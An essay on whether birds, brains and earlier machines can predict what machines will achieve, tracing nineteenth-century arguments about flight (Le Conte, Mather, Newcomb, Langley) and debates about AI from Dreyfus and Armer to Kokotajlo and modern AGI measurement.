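# Whether nature or past technology can tell us what machines will eventually do

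## What does it mean to judge machines by nature or by earlier technology?

People often judge what a machine will be able to do by comparing it with nature or with earlier machines. They compare aircraft with birds and computers with brains, or they expect their next laptop to be faster because each of their last three was faster than the one before. Writers on flying machines made both kinds of comparison in the nineteenth century, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have made them since the 1950s. AI is the effort to build computer programs whose behaviour people would call intelligent in a human being. Some writers in both fields used these comparisons to argue that a machine was on its way, and others used the same comparisons to argue that it could never work.

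### Four claims in one comparison

A gull weighs about a kilogram and flaps its wings. Somebody who watched one cross a harbour in 1850 might have drawn any of four conclusions about flying machines:

- An existence proof: something heavier than air already flies, so heavier-than-air flight is physically possible.
- A ceiling claim: no machine will ever fly faster than the best birds, or carry much more.
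- An effort estimate: nature took an immense time to produce the gull, so engineers will need a very long time too.
- A method claim: a flying machine will have to flap.

An airliner today can weigh several hundred tonnes, and it flies faster than any bird without flapping its wings. Of the four conclusions, only the existence proof has held up well, and the others failed for reasons that apply far beyond flight.

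An example alone can't establish a limit on what machines can do. A gull flying at 40 kilometres an hour shows that this speed is possible, but not whether 400 is. Setting a limit also requires a reason why whatever holds the bird back would hold back a machine, such as a law about weight or the strength of materials. Earlier machines are equally poor evidence of a limit. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that in October 1960 a chess program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The game was good evidence about that program but hardly any evidence about what chess computers could eventually do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

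Birds prove that flight is possible, but they don't show how hard it will be for engineers to achieve. *Biological Engineering* (2025) notes that Leonardo da Vinci recorded the importance of a curved wing section for lift, one of the main clues to flight, in a codex of 1505. The Wright brothers flew nearly four centuries later, in 1903. *Biological Engineering* gives two general reasons for such delays. Engineers often cannot reproduce the materials and components of living things, and often they do not understand how the organism achieves the effect. Technical systems therefore frequently fall short of the biological ones that inspired them. But the slow evolution of flight does not show that the engineering will be slow too. Evolution took many millions of years, while the Wrights went from their first experimental kite to a powered aircraft in about four. Engineers took about four years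 or nearly four hundred, depending on whether one counts from the Wrights' kite or Leonardo's codex.

Ford, in a talk abstract from Auburn University (2019), points out that the Wrights worked on lift, stability and the dynamics of turning in air, and were not trying to build an ornithopter, a machine that flies by flapping its wings. Ford's history is a little too simple, since George Cayley had sketched a fixed-wing craft as early as 1799, and Leonardo's curved wing came from looking at birds. The Wrights could safely borrow from a bird the principle that holds for any wing, but feathers and flapping are only one way of using it.

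### From birds to brains

The existence proof needs an extra step when it is applied to thinking. A bird shows that a heavier-than-air object can fly, and a flying machine is another heavier-than-air object. A brain shows that a physical system can think, but most people want a conclusion about computers, which are a particular kind of physical system. The argument must therefore also show that this kind can think.

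Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977), a magazine adaptation of two texts from the early 1960s, compares thinking to flight. Natural laws keep a bird in the air, and once people understood those laws, even imperfectly, they could build aircraft. The article argues that the brain's handling of information must follow natural laws too, and that once people understand them, there is no reason why a computer could not do the same. The argument is sound about the laws, but it assumes that people will come to understand the brain well enough and that whatever they understand will run on a computer.

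Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI, accepted the existence proof but rejected that last assumption. He divided intelligent activity into four types and held that digital computers could manage only two. Significant progress on the other two, he argued, would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was "the only existing prototype". Dreyfus thus used the brain, which the optimists cited as proof of possibility, to make a claim about method, and from that claim he inferred a limit on what any digital computer could do.

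In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe and reject an argument from physics that nothing in principle prevents a machine from simulating a brain. The argument has three premises. The first is that the brain is a finite physical system, and the second is that its states change over time according to physical laws. The third, a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, is that a universal quantum computer (a general-purpose machine that computes with quantum states) can simulate any finite physical system as closely as one likes.

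As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical, but they reply that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Even if it is true, they add, it helps only someone who already has the equations and the starting state. For a brain, these would have to cover roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them, which no one can measure. Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events in one brain, and would not be a model that can cope with an open world.

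These points are strong objections to copying a brain particle by particle, but much weaker ones to building something that does the brain's work in another way, since people built aircraft without simulating birds. Landgrebe and Smith make a broader argument that also covers this second approach. They say that every program implements a mathematical model, and that no one can construct an adequate model of a system as complex as a person in a natural and social environment. In their view, learning from data does not help, because what a program learns carries over reliably only if future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, and human life keeps producing cases that do not.

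Yet people also learn from a limited past and then meet new situations. If no learner with only old experience could cope with a changing world, brains couldn't either. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a brain copes because it is a complex system and does not execute a model. That may be right, but it is again a claim about method, that only a system of the brain's own kind can do what the brain does. This claim needs its own evidence, and the history of flight is a reason to ask for a lot of it.

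### Never, or not yet

Landgrebe and Smith hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is impossible and "not merely distant or difficult". Most disagreements about machines are less absolute, and many make no progress because one person is discussing whether machines will do something and the other is discussing when. Creative Computing distinguishes the claim that thinking machines are possible from the claim that machines with human capabilities exist or will exist soon.

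Chess shows how widely judgments about machines can differ. In 1957 Simon predicted that a digital computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1965 Dreyfus observed that no program could yet play even amateur chess. A computer did eventually beat the world champion, but not until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Building a machine that could read ordinary print took longer than reaching the Moon, even though every literate person shows that reading is possible and no animal had ever flown to the Moon. In August 1957 Edwin Reifler, a researcher in machine translation, expected a device that could read a whole printed page at a glance in about two years. In 1959 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions of this kind, reported that the best estimates he knew of for a reliable and versatile print reader were five years. Dreyfus remarks that flight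 to the Moon was still science fiction then, but by 1965 the Moon project was well under way while the print reader seemed further off. Astronauts landed in 1969, and Ray Kurzweil's machine for reading ordinary print in many typefaces appeared in 1976.

"Never" and "not yet" also require different evidence. Anyone who says a machine will never be built has to name a barrier and show that no future design can get around it, and a single working machine would refute the claim. Predicting a date requires some idea of how fast the work is going and how much of it remains. The bare claim that a machine is possible is the easiest of the three to defend, because no missed deadline can refute it. That is also a weakness, and sceptics have good reason to be impatient with people who retreat to this claim whenever a forecast fails.

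### Paul Armer and the continuum of capability

Paul Armer's "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines" was one of the two texts behind the *Creative Computing* article. The essay appeared in *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 collection edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman.

Armer was more a manager of computing than a theorist of it. Born in California in 1924, he took a degree in meteorology and worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, from 1947 to 1968, according to the Computer History Museum's catalogue of his papers. For ten of those years he headed the computer science department, which built the JOHNNIAC, an early computer for engineering calculations. Stanford News' *Paul Armer, former director of Stanford Computation Center, dies at 91* (2016) reports that he visited the Soviet Union in 1959 with a delegation of American computer specialists, directed Stanford's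 computing centre from 1968 to 1970, and warned in the mid-1970s that electronic banking would reveal where people were each time they paid for something. RAND also published Dreyfus's attack on AI, after Dreyfus gave an informal talk there in August 1964, while Armer was still on the staff.

Armer's essay discusses a range of objections to intelligent machines. Its most useful idea is that ability is a continuum with many dimensions, on which people and machines hold different positions. Armer explained this by comparing a jet, a ship, a Cadillac, a jeep and a person on foot. Across an ocean, the jet is by far the fastest, but the ship carries far more cargo. The Cadillac is the most comfortable on a good road, the jeep can get through mud where the Cadillac would sink, and the person on foot does best on a staircase. Which of them is best at transport therefore depends on the load and the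 route.

The same goes for "Is the machine as intelligent as a person?" A computer of 1963 was far better than any human being at arithmetic and far worse than a small child at recognising a face. Armer treats these as positions on two separate dimensions, so neither cancels the other. Anyone making a claim about machines' limits or achievements therefore has to specify the dimension, because a machine may advance a long way on one without moving at all on another. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that machines will never match the whole range of human ability at once, still grant that language models, the AI systems that learn from large bodies of text, are very effective at writing software when people review the output carefully.

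Researchers who measure AI today work with much the same picture. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) starts from humans as "the only existing example of general intelligence", breaks human cognition into distinct abilities and tests AI systems on each. It found that the systems of 2025 solved roughly half of a set of often simple tests, and were narrower than well-educated people overall but far ahead of them on some specific tasks. Unlike Armer, the framework combines the results into a single score from 0 to 100 per cent, which requires somebody to decide how much each ability counts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes keeping the abilities separate. Evaluators would give the same tasks to an AI system and a sample of people, then profile the system across ten cognitive faculties. A system above the human median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each, while one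 in the 99th percentile on all ten would be much more capable. This approach still requires some judgement, since evaluators can calculate the score for a faculty in many ways.

Armer's central conclusion from this picture is that people can justify research on intelligent machines without proving that machines have no limit. They only need reason to think that the limit, wherever it is, lies well beyond the machines of the day. This is much easier to argue, and it focuses the debate with Dreyfus on a better question. Armer could allow that there might be a limit, and Dreyfus allowed that computers would do some intelligent things. They disagreed about how close the limit was, which nobody can learn from looking at birds.

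Researchers can set stepwise goals instead of arguing from birds and brains. They choose a limited, testable target slightly beyond what machines can do now, try to reach it, and then set another. Armer called for such milestones. The hope is that each attempt, successful or not, gives better evidence about the limits of machines than any comparison could.

The objection is that a run of successes may not lead to the goal. When Feigenbaum and Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", Dreyfus replied that by this standard a man who climbs a tree has made progress toward the Moon. Critics call the mistake the first-step fallacy, which means assuming without evidence that an early success begins a continuous path to the final goal.

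## Why did the weight of birds seem to rule out flying machines?

In 1888 Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, argued that no machine could ever fly under its own power with a person aboard. His argument was better than most claims about the limits of machines because he gave a physical reason for it. Large animals are weak for their weight, and the heaviest flying birds can barely take off. A machine carrying a person would weigh several times as much as any flying bird, so Le Conte concluded that it would never fly.

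Three years earlier, T. W. Mather had drawn the opposite lesson from birds in *Flying-Machines* (1885). He reviewed centuries of attempts, many of which had ended in broken legs, and admitted that the results so far were "far from encouraging", but he nevertheless thought success was certain. Steel is stronger than a bird's muscle, he wrote, and engineers could exceed a bird's power for its weight. He saw no need to copy a bird's movements, since a screw propeller works far better than a fish's tail and nobody would build a steam wagon by imitating a horse. But he still took birds as evidence, concluding that they "completely refute" anyone who calls a flying machine impossible.

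A twenty-pound condor shows only that something weighing twenty pounds can fly. Nobody had seen anything as heavy as a person plus an engine fly under its own power. Mather therefore still needed a reason to think the extra weight would not matter, and Le Conte thought it mattered more than anything else.

### From fifty pounds to impossible

Le Conte's article, "The Problem of a Flying-Machine", came out in November 1888 and is part of Popular Science Monthly's *Volume 34*. His reasoning has five steps:

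1. When an animal grows larger without changing shape, its strength increases as the square of its length but its weight increases as the cube.
2. Above a certain weight, then, an animal cannot fly. The heaviest flying birds weigh about fifty pounds, which shows roughly where that limit lies.
3. No engine will ever match muscle, so the limit for a machine cannot be any higher.
4. A machine with its engine and pilot must weigh at least three or four hundred pounds.
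5. Such a machine therefore cannot fly.

If the first four statements are true, the conclusion follows. Le Conte was right about the weight of the machine, and even a little generous. The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer weighed about 605 pounds without its pilot. He was also right about the law relating strength to weight. His mistakes were in how he got from that law to a figure of fifty pounds, and from birds to machines.

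### Doubling a bird

Under the square-cube law, a bird's weight grows faster than its wing area as the bird gets larger. If a bird that weighs five pounds and has five square feet of wing doubled in every dimension, its wings would be twice as long and twice as broad, so their area would be four times as great, or 20 square feet. Its body would be twice as long, broad and deep, so it would weigh eight times as much, or 40 pounds. Each square foot of wing would then have to support two pounds instead of one. The strength of bones and muscles depends on the area of their cross-section, so they would be four times as strong but have to carry eight times the load.

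The larger bird can still stay up by flying faster, because the pressure of moving air rises as the square of its speed. In a table of measurements that Mather printed, a wind of 10 miles an hour presses on a square foot with about half a pound, and a wind of 20 miles an hour with nearly two pounds. To get twice the support from each square foot, the bird has to multiply its speed by the square root of two, which means flying about 41 per cent faster.

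The power a flier needs is the drag on it multiplied by its speed. If the shape and the angle at which the bird meets the air stay the same, drag grows in proportion to weight, so the larger bird has eight times the drag and flies 1.41 times as fast. It therefore needs about 11.3 times the power, but eight times as much equally effective muscle supplies only eight times the power. Each further doubling of length widens the gap, so any given design of bird has a size beyond which it cannot stay up. Le Conte's law is true, and it explains much of why big birds struggle to take off.

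But the law alone does not set the limit at fifty pounds. The limit also depends on how much power a pound of muscle gives, and a modest change in that figure changes the limit greatly, because the power needed per pound rises only as the square root of the length. Suppose that fifty pounds really is the most that muscle can keep in the air, and that an engineer has a power plant giving twice as much power per pound of the whole machine. The machine could then be four times as long as the largest bird and weigh sixty-four times as much, or 3,200 pounds. Its frame would have to withstand four times the stress, so the engineer would also need stronger materials or a different shape, but that does not prove the machine impossible.

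Engineers are free to change the shape, and nature changes it too. Mather's article includes a table by a French investigator, M. de Lucy, of the wing area that various animals have for each pound they weigh. Dividing one by each of de Lucy's figures gives the weight that a square foot of wing has to carry:

| Animal | Square feet of wing per pound | Pounds on each square foot |
|---|---|---|
| Gnat | 48.9 | 0.02 |
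| Dragonfly | 21.65 | 0.05 |
| Cockchafer | 5.1 | 0.20 |
| Sparrow | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| Pigeon | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Vulture | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Australian crane | 0.41 | 2.44 |

The crane has less than a hundredth of the gnat's wing area per pound, yet it flies high and makes long journeys. Mather found this encouraging because it suggested that a heavy machine would not need enormous wings. He was right, if the machine could fly fast enough. A fully loaded Boeing 747 carries about 150 pounds per square foot of wing, about sixty times as much as the crane.

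The fifty-pound limit was weak evidence even about how heavy a flying animal can be. It came from a survey of living birds, and *Argentavis*, an extinct bird that palaeontologists described in 1980, probably weighed around 150 pounds. Birds must also find enough food, grow new feathers and hatch from eggs, and any of these could limit their size before the physics of flight did.

Le Conte's claim about muscle had even less evidence behind it. Nobody in the nineteenth century had a reliable figure for the power of a flying bird. Some treatises put it at ten to a hundred times that of other animals of the same weight, while others found that a flying bird works no harder than a running land animal. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* mentions Borelli's old estimate of 400 horsepower for a goose and calls it "simply ridiculous". The same article describes a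 small steam engine that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler and gave more than one horsepower. A wild goose often weighs more than this engine, and it must use far less than one horsepower in flight. If these figures were even roughly right, an engine had already produced more power per pound than muscle, at least on a small scale and for a short run.

### The reply in the correspondence column

In February 1889 Popular Science Monthly printed a letter replying to Le Conte. The letter calculated how much wing and power a large machine would need, without disputing the square-cube law. It started with a thirty-pound vulture, which has 24.6 square feet of wing and, by the letter's estimate, needs about three quarters of a horsepower. That wing area matches the 0.82 square feet per pound in de Lucy's table. The letter then considered a machine of 600 pounds, the weight Mather had chosen in 1885.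 Such a machine weighs as much as twenty vultures, so at the same proportions it needs 492 square feet of wing and 15 horsepower.

Fourteen years later the Wrights flew a machine of almost that description:

| Machine | Weight | Wing area | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mather's example (1885), rising straight up | 600 pounds | 246 square feet | at least 18 horsepower |
| The letter's vulture, scaled up (1889) | 600 pounds | 492 square feet | 15 horsepower |
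| Wright Flyer (1903) | about 750 pounds with pilot | 510 square feet | about 12 horsepower |

The match is partly luck, because two differences roughly cancel. Three quarters of a horsepower is probably several times what a real vulture uses in level flight, but the Flyer, with its struts and wires, met far more air resistance for its size than a vulture does. Still, the letter was right to use wing area and horsepower, because an engineer can try to supply them. Le Conte had compared the total weight of a machine with that of a bird, which shows only that the machine is bigger.

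A defender of Le Conte could object, with some justification, that the letter's calculation avoids the square-cube law by multiplying everything by twenty. A vulture enlarged to 600 pounds without any change of shape would be about 2.7 times as long and have only 181 square feet of wing. To have 492 square feet, the machine needs wings about 4.5 times as long and as broad as the vulture's, and longer wings are heavier and harder to keep rigid. If the engineer accepts the smaller wings instead, then by the rule worked out above the machine must fly about 1.65 times as fast as the vulture, and it needs about 25 horsepower instead of 15. So the square-cube law makes the machine harder to build by a definite amount, and whether that is too much depends on the engine.

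The strongest point in Le Conte's favor is how heavy the engines of the 1880s were. In 1884 the Tissandier brothers drove a balloon with an electric motor that produced one and a half horsepower and weighed some 616 pounds, more than the letter's entire machine. The French engineer Dupuy de Lôme, who feared a fire near flammable gas, had used men to turn his balloon's propeller, which took about 2,000 pounds of crew for each horsepower. *Five Smart Men Who Didn't Invent the Airplane*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Thomas Edison and the inventor Hiram Maxim both came to think that a practical machine would have to wait for a good internal-combustion engine. They were right. Le Conte had much the same evidence but concluded that a practical machine would never come. For that he needed a reason why engines would stop improving before they were light enough, and he had only his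 high opinion of muscle.

A machine needed more than power to fly. Mather describes a model that John Stringfellow showed at the Crystal Palace in London in 1868. It weighed twelve pounds with its boiler and water, and its engine produced a third of a horsepower. That is one horsepower for every 36 pounds, slightly better than the letter's vulture, which had one for every 40. At the exhibition, the model ran down a sloping wire but did not rise.

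### What Langley measured and Le Conte took back

Le Conte changed his mind because of evidence from Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Allegheny Observatory in Pennsylvania. In *Story of Experiments in Mechanical Flight*, Langley traces his interest in flight to a scientific meeting at Buffalo in 1886, where a Mr. Lancaster described how birds soar. Some of Lancaster's statements sounded paradoxical, but Langley thought the talk deserved more attention than the audience gave it. He then built a whirling arm, a long beam that swings a test surface through the air at a known speed, to measure the forces on the surface.

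Langley found that a flat plate held nearly level and moved fast through the air needs surprisingly little power to stay up. One horsepower could support as much as 200 pounds. At that rate a 600-pound machine would need three horsepower, a fifth of what the letter had allowed. This was too optimistic for a real aircraft, which also needs power to push its body, struts and pilot through the air. Maxim's very large steam-driven machine of the 1890s needed a good deal more power than he had expected, and the Wright Flyer carried about 60 pounds for each horsepower. Langley's result still damaged Le Conte's case, because it showed that the support a machine gets from the air depends heavily on how it moves, and that it can do much better than by beating the air downwards.

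Mather had come close to this using other people's measurements. He calculated that his 600-pound machine would need at least 18 horsepower to lift itself straight off the ground by driving air downwards. He then supposed that it had a flat surface tilted at five degrees and faced a wind of 23 miles an hour. According to a table of experiments from New Zealand, the wind would lift this surface with 278 pounds of force and push it backwards with only 56. The machine could then hold its place with seven and a half horsepower, less than half the power it needed to rise vertically. A machine running along the ground at 23 miles an hour in still air meets the same wind.

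In 1894 Le Conte withdrew his argument and named two mistakes in it.

One mistake in Le Conte's argument was to treat a difficulty of flapping as a difficulty of flying. A bird uses the same wings to hold itself up and to drive itself forward, so they must be light enough to flap and strong enough to bear its weight as they do. Its muscles must also move them against the air at every stroke. These demands become very hard to meet as the bird gets bigger. In a machine, a fixed wing can provide the lift while a propeller provides the thrust. Because the wing doesn't have to move, the builder can brace it with struts and wires, and the engine only has to overcome drag.

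The other mistake was to overlook how fast an engine can burn fuel. An animal can burn food only as fast as it can digest it, take in oxygen and get rid of the heat. A furnace doesn't have these limits, because a stoker can add fuel and force in more air. Muscle may well be more efficient than a steam engine, meaning that it turns a larger share of its fuel's energy into useful work. But the engine can still produce more power, or work per second, for its weight because it burns fuel so much faster. Staying in the air depends on power, while efficiency mainly affects how far the machine can go before it runs out of fuel.

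Le Conte deserves credit for retracting his argument that flying machines were impossible. He kept some of his doubts about them, which was reasonable, because the failure of that argument didn't show that such a machine would work. In 1894 nobody had flown a powered machine with a person aboard, and nobody knew how to keep one level in a gust or land it safely.

The optimists were often wrong about how people would fly. Mather correctly predicted human flight but rejected the fixed wing with a separate propeller, the general arrangement of nearly every aeroplane since. That arrangement was already an old idea when Le Conte wrote. Mather describes an English design by William Henson from 1842 that used it, and an 1874 machine by Moy that was to reach flying speed by running along the ground on wheels. He made fun of both. He also said of Stringfellow's model that no large machine of that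 kind could have any practical value, even if the model had flown. Mather wanted a machine that could lift itself straight up.

### Newcomb's condor and Newcomb's watchmaker

Simon Newcomb, the best-known astronomer in America, revived the weight argument in September 1901 in *Is the Airship Coming?*, an essay for *McClure's Magazine*. At first he declined to say yes or no, because he knew that philosophers had declared things impossible that other people later did, and he did not want to make the same mistake.

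Newcomb then imagined doubling every dimension of a flying machine, as one might with a bird, and found that its weight would increase eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. The larger engine would give more than four times the horsepower but less than eight. A builder could save weight by keeping the parts as thin as those of the smaller machine, but the larger machine would then be weaker. Newcomb saw the same rule in animals. Fleas are agile, elephants are unwieldy, and an animal one size larger than an elephant would totter under its own weight. He put the limit for flying animals at the condor, which weighs much less than a man and "is said to fly with difficulty when gorged with food".

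He therefore predicted that the first successful flying machine would be the smallest one possible, made by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect. Once it existed, people could see whether a slightly larger one was possible.

This makes some sense, since small machines are easier to get into the air and did come first. Mather had already mentioned Alphonse Pénaud's flying models, though he thought them too small to matter. But Newcomb was out of date about how small the first fliers would have to be. In May 1896, over five years before the essay appeared, one of Langley's steam-driven models flew more than 3,000 feet over the Potomac with nobody aboard. It weighed about 25 pounds, and its engine and boiler alone were far heavier than any insect, though Newcomb could have said, correctly, that a model is not a useful machine.

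Newcomb was more specific about a machine for one person. He said it would need a sheet of metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tonnes, close to his limit, but no metal that thin would be stiff. A wing doesn't have to be a sheet of metal, though. The Wrights stretched cotton cloth over a wooden frame and tied two wings together with struts and wires, which made the whole structure rigid without any heavy parts. Newcomb's sheet would also have covered 400 square metres, more than eight times the area of the Flyer's wings, which carried a person with about 47 square metres.

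An aeroplane can glide when its engine fails, but Newcomb thought that any engine failure would be fatal because the machine would fall "like a wounded bird". A ship that breaks down stays afloat until help comes, and he doubted that anyone would go to sea if ships sank whenever their engines stopped. The danger was real, but Mather had explained in 1885 how a bird tips its wings forward and turns a fall into forward motion, and Otto Lilienthal made about two thousand flights in Germany in the 1890s without an engine. Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, so gliding was not safe, but he had shown that a person could travel through the air on fixed wings.

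In the same month as Newcomb's essay, Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago that people already knew how to build wings that would carry an engine and its operator, and engines light and strong enough to drive them. The remaining problem was control. "Inability to balance and steer still confronts students of the flying problem", he said, in a passage that *The Wright Brothers* reprints. Newcomb thought that a machine for even one person would require a new metal or a new force, and he hardly discussed control, which Wright was working on. Orville Wright made the first powered flight 27 months later.

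### Why past wonders were not enough

Newcomb's forecast failed, but one warning in his essay still holds. People who hoped for flight often answered objections by saying, in his words, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". Newcomb called this a bad inference, especially about a wonder that people have long sought and never found. Inventors surprised people with the steamship and the telegraph, but that doesn't show they can do any particular thing somebody names.

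Newcomb's examples are well chosen. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky, and the public had laughed at the scientists who called the idea absurd. Newcomb thought the scheme was like trying to raise the tide in New York Harbour with dynamite, which nobody would have attempted. Mathematicians had also tried for thousands of years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, to trisect an angle and to double a cube. Later mathematicians proved that none of these can be done by the methods the Greeks allowed, a straightedge and compasses, which is why long effort and great progress elsewhere had not brought a solution any closer.

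Newcomb suggested that flight might be a problem of the same sort as squaring the circle with a compass and straightedge. The comparison fails because the proof about the circle depends on fixed rules, which let it cover every construction possible with those two instruments. There were no such rules for flying machines, so a builder could use a new engine, material or arrangement of wings. Newcomb's calculation applied to machines that kept the same shape as they were made larger, and he could not show that every possible machine had to do so.

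Newcomb also read too much into the long history of failure. He noticed that someone asked in 1801 to imagine the coming century's wonders would probably have named the flying machine and missed the railway and the telephone, and concluded that the obvious, long-studied problems are not the ones that get solved. But a long search is evidence against success only if the searchers had what they needed. The monks and tumblers who jumped from towers with feathers on their arms had no engine and no measurements of lift, so their failures are very weak evidence about a machine that has both. Newcomb wrote less than sixty years after Henson's design, and for most of that time there was no light, reliable engine of ten or fifteen horsepower.

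## Do evolved systems set a limit on what machines can do?

Le Conte and Newcomb both treated the heaviest flying bird as a guide to the heaviest possible flying machine. That would have been reasonable if evolution always arrived at the best design physics allows. People often reason the same way about the brain. They doubt that a few decades of engineering can produce something cleverer than a human being when hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have not.

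### What natural selection has to work with

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring than its rivals in a particular place and time. It acts only on variations of animals that already exist, and every intermediate form has to survive, whereas an engineer can start again with a new design. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in the retina, which gives each eye a blind spot. The octopus, whose eye evolved separately, has its fibres behind the light-sensitive cells and has no blind spot. Vertebrates have kept the worse layout for about 500 million years, probably because no series of small, useful changes leads from one to the other.

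A living thing also has to build itself. A bird grows from a single cell, must stay alive at every size as it grows, and replaces its feathers while it still needs to fly. Its cells work at body temperature with whatever its food contains, so they can't make steel bones or a furnace. A mechanic, by contrast, can assemble an engine while it isn't running and order the parts from a foundry.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2012) give several reasons why evolution was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits. Where life is dangerous, an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Much of the selection on our ancestors was for traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites that kept evolving. Engineers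 who want only intelligence can ignore most of these factors.

Still, selection can come very close to a physical limit when a trait matters constantly and can improve in small steps. A rod cell in the human retina can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light of a given colour. Some enzymes work almost as fast as molecules can drift into them, so a perfect enzyme would be hardly any faster. Engineers also keep learning from features that evolved long ago. *Bio-Inspired Drag Reduction, Power Management, and Energy Harvesting* (2025) reviews many that might save energy in aircraft and drones, including tiny drag-reducing ridges on birds' feathers.

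In these cases, though, the limit comes from physics, and biologists can measure how close the organism is to it. They can't infer this from the age of the design, since the same eye that has nearly perfect rod cells also has a blind spot. A limit on one task also doesn't extend to others. No camera can detect less than one photon, but cameras can record X-rays, which the human eye can't see.

### Would the brain look any different if AI were easy?

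Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, programs with many adjustable connections that engineers set by training on examples. Sceptics often point out that the brain is far more complex than these networks, that nobody fully understands it, and that it learns from less data and uses less energy. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo accepts all this but argues that it is almost no evidence that it will be hard to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

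The argument starts from a thought experiment. Suppose that engineers could build transformative AI from a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long. Would human brains look any simpler in that world? Kokotajlo thinks not, for five reasons:

- Evolved things are usually hard for people to understand, even when a simple machine can do the same job. Before the Wrights flew, people watched buzzards soar without flapping and could not explain it.
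- A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth even harder. Selection would favour a smaller brain with clever shortcuts.
- Ten times as much training would mean a much longer childhood, with more chances to be eaten. Instincts are safer.
- Selection was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it could produce elaborate refinements at little extra cost.
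- An animal with a capable but blank brain might have no interest in reproducing. Much of the brain's complexity may exist to give it the right drives, not to make it more able.

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Suppose the brain would certainly be complex if AI were hard, and 99 per cent likely to be complex if AI were easy. Someone who starts with even odds and learns that the brain is complex should then raise the probability that AI is hard from 50 per cent to about 50.25 per cent. If Kokotajlo's reasons are right, listing more of the brain's impressive features hardly changes the odds.

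Kokotajlo leaves open whether some arguments from the brain succeed. A good one must name a property of the brain and show both that transformative AI probably needs it and that engineers won't find a way to supply it soon after their networks match the brain in size and training time.

The essay applies this to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. It would be a weak argument to point out only that people learn from far less data than AI does. A better argument includes the claim that an AI running a company or designing chips would get few examples, and each mistake would be expensive. By the time it had learned enough, its skills might be out of date. The argument meets the other condition with the claims that researchers have failed to solve the problem for decades and that larger networks improve too slowly for size alone to close the gap. Kokotajlo calls this a good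 argument but does not accept it, partly because some of its claims seem false to him. He also suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air. Aircraft did not need the efficiency, and inventors solved the control problem within a few years.

Data efficiency has so far proved less necessary than the argument assumed, at least for some skilled work. Language models learn from trillions of words, far more than anybody could read in a lifetime. Yet Dan Fu, who runs a team that makes AI programs faster, said in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, could already help write the low-level programs that run on AI chips. This is some of the hardest work in Fu's field. However, programming has two advantages that running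 a company lacks: there is plenty of code to learn from, and a computer can easily test the result.

### Engines, muscle and the first aeroplane

Kokotajlo also uses flight as evidence that AI may be near. He imagines an optimist in the late nineteenth century who expects powered flight within a few years of engines matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The modern counterpart expects human-level AI a few years after engineers can train a brain-sized network for as long as a human lifetime. In both debates, a doubter replies that nobody knows which variables matter and that evolution needed billions of generations.

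Kokotajlo guessed, before he had any data, that the ratio of power to weight was the crucial variable in flight. An assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for historical engines, which showed that the ratio improved steadily and matched that of bird muscle at about the time of the first powered flight. The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines, the bird figure comes from a single species, and many of the steam engine weights are for whole locomotives. But Kokotajlo argues that even a twofold error in the bird figure would not change the pattern. He also found that human muscle produces only about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, which helps explain why people who strapped on wings and flapped them failed to fly.

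Individual engines fit the pattern less well. The Wright Flyer's engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, which is roughly 110 watts per kilogram. A bird's flight muscle produces about 100 to 200 watts per kilogram in sustained flight, so the two were close. But the small steam engine in Scientific American had already produced more than 125 watts per kilogram, if the magazine's figures were right. Charles Manly's engine for Langley's full-size aeroplane produced 52 horsepower and weighed about 207 pounds with its cooling water, which is more than 400 watts per kilogram. That was almost four times as much as the Wrights' engine, but Langley's aeroplane fell into the Potomac twice in 1903, the second time nine days before the Flyer flew.

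Kokotajlo can accept this, because he says that insight and experiment determined who flew first but not in which decade. That is plausible, since the Wrights could not have flown with the heavy electric motors of 1884. But matching bird muscle had no special importance in itself. A fixed wing with a propeller needs less power than a flapping wing of the same weight, so a well-designed aeroplane could have flown with a weaker engine. Langley's aeroplane could not fly even with a much stronger engine.

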